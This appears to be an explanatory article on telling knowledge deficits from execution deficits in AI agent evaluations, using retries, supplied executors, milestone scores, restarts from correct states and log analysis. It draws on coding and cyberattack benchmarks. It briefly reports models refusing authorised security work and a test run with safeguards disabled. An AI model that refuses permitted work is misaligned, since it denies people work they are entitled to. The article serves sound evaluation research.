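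The gap can be large in real tests too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pools the attempts of all the agents on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of computer tasks. A judge who always picked the best attempt would score 98.9%. That figure combines many agents, so it overstates what a person could get from any one of them.

How much a harmful user gains from repeated attempts therefore depends on the field. Recognising success in a capture-the-flag task takes no skill, but a novice with ten different plans for a laboratory experiment may have to try them all to find out which would work.

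*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out what it takes to make a chain of steps reliable. It shows that repeated checking by an imperfect checker can help, but only if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If a checker accepts 90% of correct runs and 10% of incorrect ones, a run from agent A or B that passes the check is correct about 57% of the time. If it accepts both equally often, the figure is 13%, the same as without a check.

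Checking each step takes far less work than checking whole runs. With a perfect check after every step and a retry after each failure, agent A would finish the 40 steps in about 42 tries in total, and agent B in about 47. So even agent B can overcome its lack of knowledge if someone can recognise the right answer to the knowledge step. Recognising the answer is often easier than producing it, but it still takes some understanding of the subject unless a simple test reveals it. Without such a test, a partner who doesn't understand the subject can rescue agent A but not agent B, as in the table.

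Software can do some of this checking. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs under fixed rules. The solution took more than a million steps, and the system made no mistakes. At each step it sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

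p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a lead of three votes, agent A's success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99.99%, and its success rate on the whole task from 13% to 99%. Agent B would get worse. Its success rate on the knowledge step would fall from 13.4% to 0.4%, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model already prefers. (If B's wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, the right one might still win.)

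The gain for agent A is an upper limit because it requires the votes' errors to be independent. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally when models had to keep a running sum. Meyerson and colleagues also split their puzzle into tiny steps in advance, which few real tasks allow. Still, their result shows that a better scaffold can sometimes eliminate an execution deficit without a human partner.

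Retrying also helps less when the success rate is an average over many tasks, since an agent tends to fail the same ones each time. Fithian and his co-author found that an AI system's repeated runs at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The share would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the system and how long the task takes a human.

### Why the hazard can fall across tasks and rise within a run

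A declining hazard rate is compatible with early errors making later ones more likely, even though that effect should make an agent more likely to fail as it goes on. METR's curves compare success rates on short and long tasks rather than following individual runs, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's chance of a fatal error at the first step is 1% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one. Small mistakes accumulate during the run, so both chances rise steadily and double by step 11.

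The average chance of failure at the first step is 10.5%. By step 11, only 3% of the runs on hard tasks are still going, compared with 86% of those on easy tasks. The remaining runs are nearly all on easy tasks, and their average chance of failing at step 11 is 3.3%. The hazard has doubled in every surviving run, but anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that it had fallen by two thirds.

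Ord raised the possibility of such mixing in a footnote to his 2025 essay. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that no Weibull or log-logistic curve of success against task length, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. (METR uses the log-logistic curve.) Hamilton's values of k below 1 therefore do not show that agents become less likely to make errors as they work.

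Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard changes during the task. Two runs face the same total hazard, so the chance that both succeed is the chance of surviving twice that hazard. If the hazard is constant, this equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The equivalent task is less than twice as long if the hazard rises, because hazard then builds up faster later in the task, and more than twice as long if it falls.

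Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. It did not show a falling hazard for any model, and it suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data release. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice in a row at a task as to succeed once at a task 1.2 times as long.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker in METR's newer release. Nine of ten leading models show the pattern in the main analysis, but none does when Zhao keeps only the tasks for which METR timed people instead of estimating the time. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that long tasks differ from short ones only in length.

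Some results in *Beyond pass@1* cast doubt on that last assumption. The model GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But few errors can have accumulated by the first subtask, so it seems at least as likely that the long tasks were harder from the start.

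How much a partner can help depends on which explanation is right. If one error makes others more likely, repairing it early also prevents some later ones, and the partner formula understates the benefit. If agents fail long tasks because these more often require knowledge the model lacks, those failures resemble agent B's, and a partner without that knowledge will not prevent them. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, which would also let researchers plant errors at known points and see what follows.

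## Experiments that separate knowledge from execution

Agents A and B had the same unaided score, although only A knew the subject. An experimenter can tell such agents apart by supplying either the knowledge or a reliable helper to carry out the model's decisions, then checking whether the score improves. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, mostly on harmless tasks.

### A task that needs no outside knowledge

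Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by supplying both the knowledge and the plan. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, a model that receives these words first should answer 88 and then 57. The dictionary contains all the facts the task requires, and the order of the words is the plan.

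Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 words in more than half of its runs. At a steady accuracy of 99% per word, it would have taken 69 words for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

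Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. A question-and-answer test of either skill alone would not have revealed this decline.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured the most words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 could handle 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results date from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

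Newer models still do worse on longer tasks of other kinds. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. The model had the same knowledge in both set-ups, so at least part of the drop looks like an execution deficit.

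### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the running-total task, the models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not count twice. The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. They did worse still as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion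 parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. A possible cause is that models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were largely immune to self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Gemma3 models asked to think step by step still self-conditioned. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reasoning models avoid self-conditioning because their training rewards right answers, or because the set-up deletes their earlier reasoning before each new turn. Current agents mostly run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning of this simple kind probably explains fewer of their failures.

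The evidence from agents is mixed. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is loose because an agent that repeats a bad approach for lack of a better idea looks much the same. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. However, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from an error also recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types may be easier to recover from, so this doesn't prove that the agents learned from experience, but it suggests that an early mistake need not start a decline.

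An agent's mistakes also differ from those in the running-total task because they change files or databases as well as text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. They edited the record, left the wrong value in place, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured what share of the next two or three entries ended up correct:

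| What the new agent saw | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The original record | 50% |
| A record falsified to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original record and a note that named the mistake and gave the right value | 66% |

Both the falsified record and the truthful note contained the right value, so access to the value can't explain why the record hurt and the note helped. An agent that reads the falsified record may think the entry needs no more work. Pakhomov and colleagues leave this explanation open, because the two edits also differ in other ways, such as whether the information comes from the user.

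The result suggests that a person can help an agent a good deal by telling it plainly about its mistake. But the note also supplied the answer, so the experiment does not show how much a person could help by pointing out a mistake without knowing how to fix it.

### A fixed executor

In the reverse experiment, the model under test does not have to execute the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research. The tested model, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but cannot run them itself. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports the results. The Coder always uses Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model is the Researcher.

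TasteVal has eight tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and budget. The best expert attempt at each task served as the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data instead of a failure.

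Every Researcher uses the same Coder, so differences in coding skill cannot explain why one Researcher does better than another. The Coder could still help a weak Researcher by making research decisions for it. To prevent this, a monitoring model checks that the Coder can carry out each request without making such decisions. *OrchBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using a simulator as the executor. Models write plans for dividing work among several agents, and the simulator runs every plan by the same fixed rules.

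Weaknesses in judgement are easier to see when execution is held constant. The strongest experts in TasteVal measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. The Coder would have run the repeats, so poor execution does not explain this, though the model may know the principle and fail to apply it.

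Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. It reached 0.80 times the experts' efficiency alone and 0.84 times with the separate Coder, a difference well within the noise. This suggests that splitting the work does not make a model look much less able than it is. Because the Coder was also Opus 4.8, the comparison cannot show whether poor execution holds a model back. Testing that would require running a weaker model both ways and checking whether it did much better with the Coder.

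TasteVal covers only part of what makes a good researcher. Its tasks come with a fast and accurate measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this measure on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The tasks also leave out the choice of problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by models with what human researchers went on to publish, and the models fell well short. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to judge pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the humans. Both benchmarks measure agreement with human choices, so a model with better judgement than the humans could score badly. TasteVal avoids this by scoring the results of the experiments.

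### Supplying expertise on realistic tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written expertise helps agents on 87 professional tasks. Each task comes with "skills", folders of instructions by people who know the field. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, from 42.0% to 70.8%, and smallest in mathematics, from 45.7% to 55.4%. In cybersecurity, the pass rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

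These gains suggest that many of the failures, especially in science, came from a lack of knowledge. But the skills can also include ready-made scripts, which reduce the agent's work as well as supplying knowledge. The remaining failures are not all failures of execution, because the skills cover a class of problems and may omit something that a particular task requires.

Agents did not benefit from writing their own skills first. On the three combinations Li and colleagues tested, the pass rate was 8 to 12 percentage points lower than without skills. *Skill∞* (2026) found the same pattern on SkillsBench tasks, with pass rates of 45.5% without skills, 56.4% with human-written ones and 42.9% with the agent's own. If the agents had known the right procedures and only needed a reminder, writing them down should have helped. Some of the skills they wrote were wrong but stated with confidence,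 which suggests that the agents lacked the knowledge. But in other runs the agent never found the skills it had written, or spent effort writing them that it needed for the task.

A supplied plan can also help when the agent has to work through a person. In the telephone-support tasks of *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent has to guide a simulated customer who controls the phone. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, solved more problems when they received the exact sequence of actions in advance. In a separate comparison, their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points lower when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled the phone themselves. A model may therefore be less useful to a novice than its knowledge suggests, at least if real novices are as hard to guide as the simulated customers.

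### Supplied information and executors in cyberattack tests

Several cybersecurity tests give agents different amounts of information about the same targets. *BountyBench* (2025) tested eight agents on finding weaknesses in real software. Only two had a success rate distinguishable from zero when given no information about the weakness, but all eight did when given its general class and the title of the report that disclosed it. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.6 a vulnerable program, with or without the repaired version for comparison. Access to the repaired version raised the share of successful attacks from 10% to 25%, a difference of only three tasks out of 20.

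The agents received facts about a particular target that a human expert would also have had to discover, so these gains are not evidence that the agents lacked knowledge of the subject. SkillsBench comes closer to testing such knowledge because its rules forbid instructions that contain the solution to a specific task.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment in which a model was given software to carry out its choices on a harmful task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on attacks against 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts per network in each set-up. The model captured at least one key file or machine in three of the networks when it had to write its own commands, with a prompt designed with an expert's help. It succeeded in 37 when it only had to choose high-level tasks for specialised software to carry out.

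A low score on the first set-up would have been poor evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe. But poor execution does not explain the whole difference, because the specialised software itself contains much of the expertise. In a variant on ten of the networks, models had to combine 19 ready-made actions without the high-level tasks, and none of the ten models tested succeeded on any network. With the full system, every model, including small and cheap ones, succeeded on six to nine of these networks. This suggests that the plan required little specialist knowledge from the model.

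Singer and colleagues also replaced the specialised software with agents running Sonnet 3.5. The system failed on all three networks tested when these agents did all the work. With only one component replaced, it could still succeed on all three, depending on which component it was. Evaluators can use such swaps to find out which parts of a task a model cannot yet carry out.

### How to build both versions of a harmful-task test

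An evaluator could run the same task with the knowledge supplied, with a reliable executor supplied, and with neither. Suppose that a model makes good enough decisions about the subject with probability k and carries them out well enough with probability e, and that the two are independent. Then

P(success alone) = k × e

P(success with knowledge supplied) = e

P(success with executor supplied) = k

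The executor score minus the knowledge score estimates k − e. A positive difference means that execution is the weaker of the two, and a negative one means that knowledge is. For the first version of the two agents, with k and e at 90% and 10% for A and the reverse for B, the scores would be:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 9% | 9% |
| With knowledge supplied | 10% | 90% |
| With executor supplied | 90% | 10% |
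| Difference (k − e) | +80 points | −80 points |

The evaluator can also test whether the agent's deficits are independent. If they are, its score without help should equal the product of its two scores with help. If it scores much lower than that, the deficits probably make each other worse. For example, an agent that loses its notes may also start to make bad decisions.

For the version with supplied knowledge, experts would write down the correct plan and the facts behind it. The comparison run should include a note of the same length with no useful content, since Pakhomov and colleagues found that even an empty note can change an agent's behaviour. Evaluators could also supply the knowledge in stages to learn how much of it the model lacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) stages its hints about targets in this way. Agents that attack web applications receive only the address at the first level,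 the location of the weaknesses at the second, and their type at the third. A complete plan for a harmful task would itself be dangerous, so evaluators might have to use a harmless task that calls for similar skills.

The executor could be software, a fixed agent or a trained person who only carries out the model's instructions. Laboratory work would require a person, again working on a harmless stand-in. As in TasteVal, someone has to check that the executor does not make decisions that the model should make. The resulting score is a rough upper limit on what a novice could achieve by following the model, because a novice will usually be a worse executor. Measuring uplift would also require the novice's score without the model.

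Knowledge and execution are easier to separate in artificial tasks than in real ones. In the running-total task, a complete plan exists from the start and each step has one right answer. Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In a real project, an unexpected result may force a change of plan, and noticing that something has gone wrong can take expertise. Their experiment shows that a model can fail even when it has all the knowledge it needs, but not how many failures on harmful tasks happen for this reason.

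On realistic tasks, imperfect versions of both tests tend to make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. If the supplied plan leaves out some expertise, failures caused by the gap look like poor execution. If the executor contributes its own expertise, the model gets credit for it. An evaluator can reduce the first error by letting an expert answer the agent's questions throughout the run, and can detect the second by pairing the executor with a model known to lack the subject knowledge. If that pair also succeeds, either the executor is supplying the knowledge or the task needs very little.

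## Partial scores and restarts from correct intermediate states

Evaluators can also find where an agent fails by dividing the task into stages. Milestone scoring measures how far the agent gets without help by giving credit for each intermediate result it reaches. An oracle restart places the agent at a later stage, with all earlier work done correctly, to test whether it could complete that stage if someone else did the earlier ones.

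### Credit for part of a task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions into subtasks, which are questions with short answers that a program can check. In one task, the first question asks which file contains the login details, the second asks which file contains the main weakness, and the last asks for the flag.

An unguided agent receives only the goal, while a guided agent receives the questions in order and moves on after one answer to each, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with one attempt per task. The table shows the three models that came first on at least one measure.

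| Model | Tasks solved unguided | Tasks solved guided | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

o1-preview solved almost half of the subtasks but found only four of the 40 flags, with or without guidance. By its pass rate it looks clearly weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it did slightly better on the subtasks.

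The questions in a guided run give away information, so guided and unguided scores are not comparable, and the difference between them does not measure missing knowledge. In the task described above, GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the weakness. The next question named that file, and GPT-4o then answered everything else correctly, including the flag. It scored four out of five on the subtasks, and its guided run counts as a success.

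The step limits also differed. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided agent had five for each subtask. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) counts 171 subtasks in Cybench, so a guided agent had about 21 steps per task on average. But it could not save steps for the hardest part, and it had to find the flag within the last five. Guidance could therefore make a task easier or harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks without it and six with it.

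Subtask scores depend on the set-up as much as pass rates do. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company Alias Robotics makes security models, also allowed one attempt and five steps per subtask. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2%, well below what o1-preview managed two years earlier in Zhang and colleagues' set-up. Opus 5.5 is a far stronger model, so its low score is unlikely to reflect what it knows. Refusals may explain some of the shortfall, since Mayoral-Vilches reports that frontier models routinely decline even authorised security work. Another model, Kolibri-1, solved 5.3%. An audit of its logs attributed this to aimless exploration and to the software that extracted its answers.

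### Progress on the cyber ranges

On its cyber ranges, AISI counts how many steps of the attack the agent completes and gives it no questions to answer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on the range The Last Ones and never finished. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

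The partial scores were a useful warning here. Every model before Mythos Preview had a pass rate of zero, so Opus 4.6 had the same pass rate as a model that never got past the first step. The step count showed that Opus 4.6 could already get halfway, about two months before another model finished, but not how hard the second half was or how soon a model would complete it.

GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy would have been harder to foresee. On Irregular's single challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attack and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. A modest gain on single skills accompanied a jump from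 no successes to success in every uninterrupted run, as one would expect if errors compound over many steps. An evaluator could tell from the single-challenge scores that GPT-5.6 Sol already had many of the skills, but could not have predicted from them that the next model would succeed so consistently.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The conditions favoured the attacker. Besides the disabled safeguards, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. However, the network was a more realistic target than The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as a company network whose design had gone through a security review.

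A milestone score doesn't measure how well an agent would do at stages it never reaches. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show a weakness in attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It may have been better at attacking industrial systems, or it may only have been better at getting through the IT sections. AISI could have found out by restarting the earlier version after those sections.

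### Averages that hide one hard stage

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in April combines three complete runs with seven that ended after about 18 steps on average, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Averages can hide more important differences. Suppose one agent stops at a random point in each run and another always stops after step 16, so that both may average 16 steps. The first will probably finish if it tries often enough, while the second will never finish alone but might complete the rest of the attack if a person does step 17 for it.

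The completion rate is a rough check on whether some steps were especially hard. If every step were equally hard and any error ended the run, an agent that averaged 16 of 32 steps would finish about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of ten, which would happen about 9% of the time under those assumptions. This is weak evidence that some later steps were especially hard for it. A list of where each run stopped would be much better evidence.

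In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says the step counts alone cannot show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's single challenges at every level of difficulty, which suggests trouble with the long plan. However, those challenges may not test the skill needed at the step where GLM-5.2 stalled.

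### Restarts and the horizon residual

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using restarts to measure whether an agent does worse in a long run than its performance on the separate stages would predict. The evaluator divides the task into stages, each with a test for completion, and declares a checkpoint for each stage in advance. Each checkpoint specifies the state of the files and machines, the history the agent can see, the information it receives and its budget.

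The agent then attempts each stage several times from its checkpoint. Its stage-success probability qᵢ is the chance that it completes stage i from there. If every stage is required and all of them lie on one path, the predicted chance of completing the whole task is the product:

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent also attempts the full task without restarts, which gives P(observed). Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as

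Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

The residual is positive when the agent does worse in the full run than its stage results predict, and negative when it does better, for example because it learns from feedback or recovers from errors that the prediction treats as fatal.

In their example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a correct state. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. If the agent achieved 41%, there would be no sign of special trouble with long tasks. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

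The evaluator can also break the residual down by stage. Let rᵢ be the chance of completing stage i in a full run, given that the agent has completed all the earlier stages. The residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) over the stages. Peng and colleagues suppose that the four terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third repair then has the largest drop in success rate, from 80% after a restart to 44% in the full run, so the evaluator should investigate there first. The cause may still lie earlier, since an edit made during the first repair might do no damage until the third.

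Measuring a residual takes many runs. By Peng and colleagues' approximate formula, 20 attempts at each repair and 20 at the full task would give a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.8 nats, so the agent might be succeeding as often as predicted or a sixteenth as often. With 100 attempts at each, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 2.0 nats. The formula assumes all attempts are independent, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

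If the agent never completes the full task, as is usual in an inability argument, the residual has no finite value, but the prediction is still useful. An agent with a predicted success rate of 41% would fail ten full runs in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the full run is harder than its separate stages. If the predicted rate is close to zero, ten failures provide almost no evidence of this.

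### Agents that build on their own mistakes

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) compared restarts with continuous work on harmless software repairs. They assembled 304 real bugs into 100 chains, in which later bugs involve code that earlier repairs changed. With restarts, the agent began each repair with code in which the project's developers had already fixed all earlier bugs in the chain, while in continuous work it began with the code as its own earlier repairs had left it.

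Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct state and 36.5% when they started from their own code, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context. All 21 combinations of model and context method did worse on their own code. Letting the agent keep its conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference on average (36.9%).

GPT-5.5's results by position in the chain show that the later bugs were not harder in themselves:

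| Position of the bug | Fixed from a correct state | Fixed from the agent's own state |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

In the simplest set-up, agents working continuously through a chain of bugs failed 663 times at the second or third bug. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same agent fixed the bug when it started from a correct state. The agent could therefore solve the problem, and an execution deficit most likely explains the failure. When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single file, the earlier repair had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

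The loss was much smaller when measured by complete chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains with restarts and in 17.0% without. Using 20.0% as the prediction gives a residual of 0.16 nats. This is consistent with the large drop per bug if most of the damage follows a failed repair. One failed repair already makes a chain incomplete, so further failures lower the score per bug but not the number of complete chains. Agents whose earlier repairs had all passed their tests seem to have done nearly as well as agents that received the developers' code. A person who corrected each failed repair before the agent continued could probably prevent much of the damage, but would have to be able to fix the bug.

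The 48% figure is probably higher than it would be for a random set of bugs, because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of the bugs from correct states. They did this to exclude bugs that were too hard in themselves. Chance also affects the figure, since an agent that can fix a bug half the time will sometimes succeed after a restart and fail in continuous work even if its earlier repairs did no harm.

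The tests are another source of error because some check for details that the bug report never mentioned. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 32.4% of the results of tests taken from existing software projects, compared with 1.4% for tests that people wrote for the benchmark.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) covers longer software projects. A planner releases each milestone once the agent has completed the ones it depends on, and every change the agent makes stays in the code. Peng and colleagues report that agents scored around 80% or higher when they started each milestone separately from a correct state, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one agent's score fell from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% in continuous work. Peng and colleagues note that this gap is not a horizon residual, because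 the separate scores still have to be multiplied along the paths that connect the milestones.

These results carry over to network attacks if early mistakes there also persist and cause trouble later. This seems likely, since an agent can break a service it will need later.

### How checkpoints can mislead

A restart can give away the answer to the hard step. Suppose an evaluator restarts an agent in the seedling task after the data cleaning and leaves an unfinished script for a mixed-effects model among the files. An agent that didn't know trays matter now only has to complete the script. Even a stage name such as "allow for differences between trays" would be enough of a hint. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend two versions of the test, one that names the stages and one that gives only the final goal.

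A restart also tends to change several things at once. The agent gets correct files, but it may lose a long and confusing history and receive a fresh budget. If it then succeeds, any of these changes could be the reason. The evaluator can make them one at a time, for example by correcting the files but keeping the history.

Milestones usually follow one solution, but an agent may find another. In the seedling task, an agent could average the ten seedlings on each tray and compare the 24 averages. This works about as well here as a mixed-effects model, but the agent would miss a milestone that required one. A later checkpoint built around the mixed-effects model would also not follow from the agent's work, so the success rates before and after that checkpoint could not simply be multiplied.

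The problem is greater on a range like Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route, so there is no intended solution to divide into steps. An evaluator could score general results, such as control of a first machine, instead of specific actions. Peng and colleagues also advise dividing a task in several reasonable ways and trusting a residual only if it has the same sign in every division.

A residual shows that the full run differs from the prediction, and roughly where, but not why. In Peng and colleagues' example from SWE-Marathon, a set of very long software tasks, none of the 71 runs in which the agent condensed its history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Condensing may have destroyed information that the agent needed, or the agent may have condensed mostly in runs that had grown long because they were already going badly. An experiment that forced or prevented condensing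 in otherwise identical runs could distinguish these explanations.

### A stage that still fails after a restart

Restarts can distinguish agents A and B, which both complete 13% of runs on the 40-step task. A is careless throughout, while B lacks the knowledge for one step. Suppose an evaluator divides the task into four stages of ten steps, and B's difficult step falls in the third.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
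|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 60% | 99% |
| Stage 2 | 60% | 99% |
| Stage 3 | 60% | 13% |
| Stage 4 | 60% | 99% |
| Predicted for the whole task | 13% | 13% |
| Observed for the whole task | 13% | 13% |

The horizon residual is zero for both agents because neither does worse in the full run than its stage results predict. A residual of zero is therefore no evidence that the model knows the subject. The stage results are more informative, since A's failures are spread evenly, as slips would be, while B fails mostly at one stage even when everything before it is correct.

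When an agent still fails a stage after restarting from a correct intermediate state, the evaluator can rule out errors from earlier stages and, if the restart clears the history, confusion from a long run. That makes a knowledge deficit more likely but does not prove one. The agent may refuse the stage or handle a required tool badly. The budget may be too small, or the test may be faulty. The checkpoint may also leave out something the agent would have discovered during the earlier stages.

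The first human team to solve the hardest task in Cybench took almost 25 hours. None of the models found the flag in the guided version, even though it pointed them towards the right technique. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to insights that experts need time to reach, which would make this a lack of knowledge. But the agents had only five steps per question and could see only their last three steps, so poor execution could also have contributed. Similarly, the 345 later failures in ChainSWE where the agent also failed from a correct state are not necessarily due to a lack of knowledge.

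The evaluator can then retest only the stage that failed, once with the missing knowledge supplied and once with a reliable executor. If neither helps, the evaluator may have supplied the wrong facts, or the agent may have more than one deficit at that stage.

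## Finding the cause of failure in the logs

Restarts and supplied executors require new runs. Evaluators usually have many old runs already, and looking for the cause of a failure in their logs takes less work. Sometimes the cause is obvious, for example when an agent refused the task in every message. More often, two or three explanations are consistent with the log, and the evaluator has to fix the suspected cause and run the agent again to find out which is right.

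### From a question to a rerun

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure based on current practice at AISI, METR and other evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles that largely agree with it. Applied to failed runs, their advice comes to seven steps:

1. Fix the question. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad to check. "Did it fail because a tool was missing?" points to something a log would contain, such as the error message "command not found".
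2. Sample the runs. The sample should include long and short runs, passes and failures, runs that hit a limit, and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.
3. Read the sample by hand and keep notes. The logs have to be complete, because a reader who can't see the agent's instructions can't tell whether it broke them.
4. Write a codebook, which is a list of categories with definitions and examples of what does and does not belong in each. A category for "other" helps to catch what the first reading missed.
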